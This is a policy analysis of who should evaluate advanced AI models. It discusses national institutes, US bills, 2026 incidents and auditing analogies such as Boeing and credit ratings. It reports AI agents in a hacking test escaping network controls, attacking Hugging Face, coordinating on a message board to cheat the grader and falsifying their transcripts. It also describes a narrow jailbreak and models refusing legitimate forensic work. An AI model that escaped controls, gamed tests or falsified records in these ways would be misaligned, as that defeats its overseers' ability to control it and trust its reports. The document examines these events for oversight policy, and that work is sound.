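Germany is still setting up its institute. The National Security Council decided to create it on 8 June 2026, and by early August a core team was at work, drawn from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy. The institute has no regulatory powers of its own. German proposals suggest funding of €60 million to €75 million a year, but these figures aren't an approved budget. LawAI recommends setting the institute up as a government-owned company, partly so that it can pay enough to compete for specialists and carry money over from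 one year to the next. Carrying money over would help with surge capacity, since incidents can happen at any point in the budget year.

Both of the institute's parent agencies have enforcement powers, and the network agency could ask the Commission to act against a developer. LawAI worries that developers will withhold information from an institute that might pass it on. It suggests that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, not information about particular developers. That could win more cooperation in ordinary times, but in an incident the regulators would need to know which company's model is failing and how, and the institute would be holding that back. An exception for declared emergencies might solve this, if developers knew about it from the start.

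### Bills that would change who evaluates

Congress could give one American body exclusive authority by statute. It hasn't, and the main proposals vary in how far they would go.

| Bill | What it would do about evaluation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they take part | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |
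| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Require transparency, independent audits and security testing for advanced models | A discussion draft in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Put oversight of advanced AI in a civilian-led federal framework | Introduced by August 2026, not enacted |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to creating a single official evaluator. Other laboratories could still test the same systems, but only the Energy Department's programme would be a condition of deployment. If the department fell behind, a developer might have to wait even if other laboratories had finished their tests. By contrast, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act gives outsiders a formal role through independent audits.

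Supporters of the FRONTIER Act are more concerned with which part of government is in charge. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency", not in the national security apparatus. A civilian agency could lead without doing all the testing itself. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* urges Congress to define each agency's job by law instead of naming a single lead for AI, and recommends that CAISSI lead evaluation. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

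### Where exclusive control exists

The table places each body under the four kinds of exclusivity described earlier. The clearest case is the classified American benchmark. The entries on skill are based partly on judgement.

| Body | Law | Access to the model | Tests or threat information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | No. Its director designates covered models, but others may test them | No right to it, though a developer might agree to near-exclusive access for up to 30 days | Yes, together with other officials cleared to use the classified benchmark | Probably not, though few others combine hacking skill with secret intelligence |
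| CAISSI | No | No. It relies on agreements with developers | No known monopoly, but it has stopped publishing its model reports | No. Its staff is very small |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No. Developers can refuse | No known monopoly | No, though its budget and pay help it recruit |
| EU AI Office | Only over enforcement, through the Commission. Others may test | No, but the Commission can compel access while developers also let others in | No known monopoly | No. The Commission can appoint outside experts |
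| Germany's AI Security Institute | No | No. It needs developers' cooperation | No known monopoly | No. It is still recruiting and has no settled scope |

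## What the incidents of 2026 showed about evaluation capacity

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Several organizations tested the models before or during these restrictions, and the public record doesn't show that a shortage of testers caused any delay. The July attack on Hugging Face strained evaluators more. OpenAI took 12 days to connect the attack to its own agents, and outside investigators published their findings more than five weeks after that.

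### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private testing organizations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of tasks.

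Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a narrower one. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. Fortune (2026) couldn't establish whether Amazon had run the tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative.

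The government acted within about a day. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the public model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A company source said officials called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The formal directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

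Anthropic says that the directive didn't explain the security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic describes it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's research after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, because people who defend software need to ask AI models exactly these questions.

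Officials were worried about the model's underlying abilities as well as this one demonstration. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

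### What the tests could settle

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to reproduce the exploit did so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

This is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. It only partly answers the officials' worry, because a narrow way around the safeguards might have led to a broader one that unlocked much more dangerous abilities. To find out, testers would have had to try extending Amazon's technique. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June, which is reassuring, but the public had been able to try for only three days.

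The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

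If that summary is fair, CAISI thought well even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, so its test results don't explain why the models had to go offline. The public learned of the government's main technical verdict on the episode from the company it favoured. Outsiders can't check that company's summary, because officials had told CAISI that month to pause its public reports.

Those involved also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, so another laboratory could have repeated the tests without bringing Anthropic and the government any closer to agreeing on what the results justified. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others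 could discover it. Amazon's finding would probably get a mixed score. It added little ability and seems to have been narrow, but it took little skill to use, and after the news coverage anyone could have guessed roughly how it worked.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in his letter that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In export control, diversion means a product reaches people who aren't supposed to have it. A test of hacking ability can't measure that risk, so part of the decision had little to do with evaluating the model. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list at any time.

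He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to detect and address security risks proactively. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense, daily talks before the settlement.

Neither Anthropic nor the government has blamed any of the 18 days on a lack of testers. During that time the two sides reviewed Amazon's evidence and negotiated, Anthropic trained the classifier, and CAISI tested it. Nobody has published how long each step took, or when CAISI started and finished. There's no evidence that a queue at CAISI added to the time, though one might have added a few days.

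### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month.

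The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government, which sounds less like asking for permission. OpenAI nevertheless objected to the arrangement and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

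Officials cited security concerns, but the public technical evidence comes from OpenAI. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. It acknowledged that benchmarks can't capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools.

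OpenAI also worked with outside experts who attacked the safeguards by hand, and used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 per processor-hour, the search would have cost over $1 million, or about a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. A government tester on that budget can check parts of a developer's work but can't repeat all of it for every new model.

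CAISI ran additional tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. OpenAI then announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government's request probably delayed the launch by less than 13 days, because OpenAI had already thought it might need to release the model in stages. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission and said the tests were voluntary.

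The extra testing may well have set GPT-5.6's launch date, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had to wait for a tester to become available. Still, CAISI had tested Anthropic's new safeguards by 30 June and finished its extra work on GPT-5.6 about a week later, so the two jobs could easily have overlapped. A third urgent request in the same fortnight might have been a much greater problem for a centre of its size.

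### How long the Hugging Face attack went unexplained

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. On 8 July they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

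Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity in its internal systems. The following day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

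| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, 27 June | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 |
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July | OpenAI finds the link, 20 July | 12 |
| Attack on Hugging Face ends, 13 July | OpenAI finds the link, 20 July | 7 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | OpenAI finds the link, 20 July | 4 |
| OpenAI finds the link, 20 July | Outside investigators arrive, 29 July | 9 |
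| Outside investigators arrive, 29 July | They publish their report, 26 August | 28 |

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, after the first alert, staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using internal software as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of that software. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different weakness in the same software.

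The fix therefore failed almost at once, and OpenAI mentions no outside check of it before the tests resumed. OpenAI's incident response leaders also didn't know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen them using a message board in late May. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Managers at the CDC had a similar problem in February 2020, when news of the failed test kits reached them slowly.

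OpenAI's monitoring tools worked on 27 June, and staff identified the right test but misjudged how serious it was. More outside laboratories would have shortened this part of the delay only if they could see the alerts too.

Hugging Face had a different difficulty, which was getting AI models to help investigate the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company analysed the attack largely with AI. According to a letter from five senators, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), it had to use a Chinese model because American ones refused too much of the forensic work. Safety filters often can't tell whether someone is studying an attack or planning one. METR's investigators later had the same problem with OpenAI's filters, until OpenAI gave them an unfiltered version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face had no such arrangement in the first days of its response,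 when it would have been most useful.

### What the government did in July

Much less is known about the government's part. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' attack only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). This fits OpenAI's timeline if the FBI was notified before 20 July. The sources' account leaves open who notified the FBI and what the bureau did next.

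The roles of CAISI and the cybersecurity agency CISA are also unclear. In its account of the initial response, OpenAI names the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and the maker of the compromised software as partners or collaborators, but no government agency. The agencies may still have worked on the case without saying so.

On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, concerned that the company had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the attack in real time. Three days later, the five senators asked the administration which agencies and officials were responsible for evaluating the risks of AI models, and whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, senators who follow the subject closely still couldn't tell who in the government would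 evaluate a model after such an incident.

### What three investigators could find out in six days

METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, and their three investigators started work at its offices that evening. They had planned to stay two days. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

The return visits changed the report substantially. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board, and the total rose to about 1,300. An inquiry that ended on schedule would have relied on less than a quarter of those transcripts and contained at least one basic mistake. One agent had coordinated much of the others' work on cheating in the test,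 but until the last visit the investigators thought its name referred to a phase of a project.

The investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts had small gaps. Other investigators could use the same check whenever they have two separate records of the same events and the developer chooses which parts of one to hand over.

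The transcripts contained far more text than three people could read. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were longer than a million word fragments, or about 750,000 words. If each had been that length, someone reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours in total, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. AI agents made a fast review possible by doing most of the reading, but it was expensive. The $400,000 in computing credits works out at about $300 per transcript.

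It also led to errors. One of the AI agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarized an attempt to slip malicious changes into Hugging Face's code, but its summary didn't make clear that the changes were malicious. When the investigators had another agent review the summary, it suggested that the summary had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, and expects that it failed to catch others.

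Even so, the investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's account emphasizes that the agents expected to find material on Hugging Face that would help them solve their tasks, but the investigators concluded that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore still leave the agents with a reason to attack.

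The test itself was part of the problem. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs in it are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents also wrongly believed that a grader would read the transcripts of their actions, and learned to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. But evaluators usually rely on transcripts to establish what an agent did, and to keep doing so they may soon need a separate copy that agents can't access.

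### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions: which models were involved, what their instructions were, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, whether they worked together and whether the test had contributed. The dates left out the message boards of May and the events of 19 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own computing systems, which set off the alert that led to the discovery. OpenAI did have outside help with the wider incident from CrowdStrike, which worked with its lawyers and checked key findings.

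The terms also excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how their behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators would have struggled to answer the first question anyway, because about 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. Disabling a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI could perhaps have kept an isolated copy for investigators to test.

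Critics argued that such an inquiry should not be called independent. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, supplied the computing power, and could decline to invite the same people next time. METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI let them quote word for word only 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report.

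In their defence, the investigators took no payment, stood by their conclusions and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report said so. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* noted that they also revealed new details about how the agents communicated, beyond what OpenAI had presented at a security conference earlier in August. Their report is unflattering enough to OpenAI that the company seems unlikely to have dictated it.

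The critics have a stronger case against the choice of questions than against the answers. The findings about what the agents did seem trustworthy within the limits METR describes, but OpenAI had a veto over what the investigators could look into, and the effectiveness of its safeguards was excluded. A public body with a legal right of access could have included that question. It would still have needed skilled people who were free at about a week's notice, a very large amount of computing power, and a model that would not refuse to read the evidence. In this case, OpenAI provided the computing power and the model.

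## The case for keeping evaluation in one public body

Outside evaluators can leak secrets, go easy on the companies that pay them, or contradict one another during a crisis. One remedy is to give the work to a single public laboratory and count only its results. Governments already do much of the checking in some dangerous industries. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, checks were expensive, the risks were uncertain and a failure could hurt outsiders, and also where a few companies dominated the industry. Advanced AI has most of these features.

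The study looked at who does the auditing and didn't measure how well it works, so it doesn't show that public audits are safer. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in the most sensitive tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They don't recommend a monopoly, and would leave many black-box tests and company audits to private evaluators under public supervision.

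### Secrets and leaks

Some AI tests are dangerous to share because they draw on secret intelligence or because the record of a successful attack could serve as instructions. Evaluators may also have access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards. Each additional organization doing this work is another place from which the tests or models could be stolen.

METR (2026) has described two near-misses of its own. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug in an app that AI had helped to write silently disabled the login, and an attacker found the server and asked an agent for its access key. The attacker then used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use enormous amounts of computing and often produce strange errors. The developer had also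 given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models began a sustained campaign against METR. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through a public website. The database was meant to hold results only from non-sensitive models, but it mistakenly included some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never found the bug and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

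After a tip-off about the campaign, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. These precautions were sensible, but a country that relied on METR alone might have had to wait for tests of unreleased models. The incident therefore supports having few evaluators, but also having more than one.

Models can also escape from an evaluator's test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this to a misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator. Public ownership doesn't guarantee safe testing, however, since the UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident in its own tests.

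Suppose each evaluator has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year. If ten evaluators all hold the same secret and leaks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 18%. That is a strong reason to limit who knows secrets such as a working attack method, which does its damage as soon as it gets out. If each of the ten instead holds only a tenth of the material, the expected loss is the same as for one body that holds everything.

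One body that held everything would also be a more attractive target. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had already gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A government monopoly would probably hold more. Governments also lose secrets. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA. Within weeks, attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals and hit computers in about 150 countries.

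Even for nuclear weapons, the United States relies on more than one laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore both design them, and each reviews the other's assessments of the stockpile. Secrecy can justify limiting some AI tests to a few organizations with security clearance, but it's hard to see why it would require limiting them to one.

### Evaluators chosen by the developer

Evaluator shopping is when a developer chooses the evaluator most likely to give a favourable result. Developers are now largely free to do this. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most useful. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI*, says evaluators audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them.

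An evaluator that wants repeat work from a company has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. An evaluator with five clients that pay equally loses a fifth of its income if one leaves after a bad report.

An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI supplied the computing power and controlled the access. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) compared METR to a Boeing lobbyist wearing a crash investigator's badge. The comparison is harsh, given how unflattering METR's findings were, but METR does need developers to keep giving it access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026)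 reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees. Such access lets an evaluator see much more, but also gives it more to lose if its relationship with the developer deteriorates.

Not every outside group depends on developers to survive. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten the group's existence. A public monopoly wouldn't necessarily be more independent, because CAISSI relies on voluntary agreements with the same developers and so also has a reason not to offend them.

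### Boeing, breast implants and credit ratings

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, called "authorized representatives", check on its behalf whether Boeing's designs meet FAA requirements. The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS before both MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

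*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, documents several failures to pass on important information. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, the two problems at the centre of the crashes, but didn't tell the FAA either. That year, 39% of the representatives who answered a Boeing survey said they perceived "undue pressure".

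The FAA's supervision was weak too. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both had followed the established certification process. Engineers in the FAA office responsible for Boeing struggled to combine certification work with oversight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing later inappropriately influenced the simulator tests of pilots' reactions that the FAA ran before letting the MAX fly again.

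The Boeing case is therefore good evidence against letting a developer's employees act for the regulator, but it does little to support a monopoly, because the FAA was already the only American body that could certify the aircraft. Taking back all the testing would have removed the representatives' conflict of interest, but the FAA managers who sided with Boeing over their own engineers could still have sided with Boeing over the FAA's own test results.

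The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. European rules let PIP choose and pay a certifier from a list of approved organizations, and it chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV made eight visits, all announced in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French regulators uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had the implants.

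Payment by PIP may help explain why TÜV didn't look harder, but the rules required little of it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or examine business records unless they had evidence of a problem. A public inspector with the same duties could have missed the fraud too. One with wider duties might have done better. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected PIP's factory in 2000, it found a series of failings in how the company made its salt-water implants.

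The EU kept private certifiers after the scandal, but it required unannounced audits and supervised the certifiers more closely. In 2023 it postponed the deadlines for many medical devices to meet the stricter rules, partly because there weren't enough approved certifiers.

Credit ratings are a clear case of evaluator shopping. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling bonds backed by American mortgages chose the agencies that rated them, paid the fees and could switch to another agency. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

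Competition may have made this worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' corporate bond ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Adding evaluators can therefore lower the standards of existing ones if companies can choose who evaluates them. Supervision was also limited, since a 2006 law barred the US securities regulator from regulating the agencies' rating methods.

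An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that private evaluators can report more accurately under different terms. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose readings other people sometimes rechecked. These auditors, who still worked for private companies, were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment mattered by itself.

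The European think tank interface points out that AI evaluation resembles credit rating more than pollution testing, because evaluators have great discretion over how they test a general-purpose model. That discretion makes leniency harder to detect, which is a good reason for a public body to choose the evaluators, pay them and recheck some of their work, but doesn't require that body to run every test.

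### Conflicting results and public accountability

Suppose one laboratory reports on Thursday that the database agent's fix works, and another reports that it fails. Officials may lose several days finding out why the results differ, and the developer will quote the result it prefers. With one official evaluator, customers and courts would at least know which result counts.

The disagreement could also help officials by revealing that one of the laboratories tested the wrong version or missed a way around the fix. A single evaluator could make either mistake without anyone noticing. Officials can limit the delay by deciding in advance what happens when results conflict, for example that the agent stays restricted until a third laboratory has tested it.

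The 737 MAX shows that disagreement between regulators doesn't always paralyse a response. China, the EU and Canada were among those that grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. If the world had waited for the FAA, the MAX would have flown for longer. But each of these authorities controlled its own airspace, whereas two American agencies issuing opposite orders about the same aircraft would have caused confusion.

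Accountability is a stronger argument for public control. Courts can review many decisions of a federal agency, and Congress can question its director or change its budget. Nobody outside a private evaluator has comparable power over it. A company that loses its market because of a bad test, or a person hurt because of one, should be able to challenge whoever made the decision.

Courts and legislatures need information to oversee an evaluator, and one with a monopoly can withhold it. CAISI stopped publishing its model reports in 2026, and the government's framework for reviewing new models was secret. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, senior leaders may have obstructed an inspector general's review of the MAX crashes even at the FAA, whose public duties are well established. An independent test result gives a judge or a senator something to compare with the official account.

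Outside assessment can also provide false comfort. CDT warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, citing a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A public body given the same narrow questions would have had the same problem.

### How an AI emergency differs from a virus

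The American COVID-19 testing failure shows the risk of relying on one source of tests, but an AI emergency would differ in several ways.

An AI emergency may involve only a few models, whereas a pandemic can require millions of tests. The comparison is therefore weaker, because one well-funded laboratory might manage all the AI evaluations. Stein and colleagues similarly point to the small number of advanced AI developers, but they estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions such as the United States might need hundreds of employees. The workload grows quickly, though, if a model's behavior depends on its tools and safeguards. Three suspect models, each with ten sets of tools and two versions of the safeguards, make 60 combinations. An agency that completed 2.5 evaluations a week would need 24 weeks to test them all, though it could start with a sample.

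The problem with COVID-19 testing in February 2020 was the CDC's faulty test kit, not the volume of specimens. The CDC's own laboratory was testing fewer than 80 specimens a day when the kit failed at other laboratories. A faulty test would do just as much damage in an AI emergency involving only one model.

AI evaluation also often lacks an agreed correct answer. A swab either contains the virus or doesn't, so laboratories could show that the CDC's test kit was faulty by running it on samples without the virus. Some AI questions are nearly as clear, such as whether an agent deleted a database, but whether a model is "safe" is much vaguer. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute notes that regulators test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient rather than judging it safe in general.

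This difference makes a single evaluator more dangerous, because its mistakes are harder to see. It also makes it riskier to let every laboratory use its own test, since officials can't easily tell a good test from a bad one. The many poor antibody tests in 2020 showed that this approach can go badly wrong even when a correct answer exists.

The developer's control over access weakens the comparison more. American hospitals had patients to test in 2020, and many could start once they had validation material and permission. An AI laboratory with government permission still can't test a closed model if the developer refuses, so relaxing a rule would add much less capacity. Developers can also choose and pay their evaluators, which has no parallel in testing for a virus. These are good arguments for a public authority with the power to demand access. The authority could share that access with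 others, as the EU's AI Act allows when the Commission appoints outside experts.

Officials can sometimes restrict a model while testing continues, which nobody could do with the virus. Slow evaluation then does less harm, as long as people can manage without the model. But nobody can recall every copy of an open model, and an agent that has broken into other systems may keep causing damage. If hospitals or power companies depend on the model, switching it off is also dangerous.

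Officials who have the power to restrict something may also fail to use it in time. In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. Officials who hesitate to act on suspicion need test results quickly, so much of the original problem with a slow evaluator remains.

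### One decision-maker or one tester?

The arguments for a single authority mostly support giving one body the final decision on whether a model may run. They give less support to a monopoly on testing, where that body may use only its own results.

| Argument | For one decision-maker | For one tester |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Weak, since several cleared bodies could share a decision | Fairly strong for a few tests that use classified information or dangerous methods, though a second cleared laboratory could run them |
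| Evaluator shopping | Strong, because one body can decide whose results count | Weak, because that body can assign and pay several evaluators |
| Conflicting results | Strong, because companies need one clear order | Weak, because a conflict may reveal an error |
| Accountability | Strong, because courts and legislatures know whom to question | Weak, because independent results help them check the answer |
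| Few models to test | Little bearing | Moderate on workload, but no protection against a faulty test |
| Access to closed models | Strong for a public power to demand access | Weak if the authority can share the access |

Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A public authority could share the first two steps and keep the third. It would still need its own skilled staff, preferably people who regularly run tests themselves. The FAA had the final say on the 737 MAX but didn't understand the software well enough to question what Boeing told it.

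The authority would also have to take outside results seriously. If it could ignore them without giving reasons, developers would soon learn to wait for the authority's own tests, and it would end up controlling testing as well as decisions. Requiring it to respond in writing within a day or two to any result from an accredited evaluator would make that less likely, and the authority would still make the final decision.

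## How outside evaluators can be accredited before a crisis

Officials who must act within two days don't have time to check whether an unfamiliar laboratory is competent. Accreditation lets someone check months earlier. The United States already certified laboratories for complex testing before COVID-19, so on 29 February 2020 the FDA could open testing to more laboratories overnight just by naming that category. AI evaluation has no comparable list of certified laboratories.

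### From a written standard to an accredited laboratory

Accreditation starts with a standard that describes a competent laboratory. For testing, the usual one is the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff skills, equipment, record keeping, impartiality and checks that a method measures what it should. It applies to almost any kind of test, so it doesn't specify how to run a particular AI evaluation.

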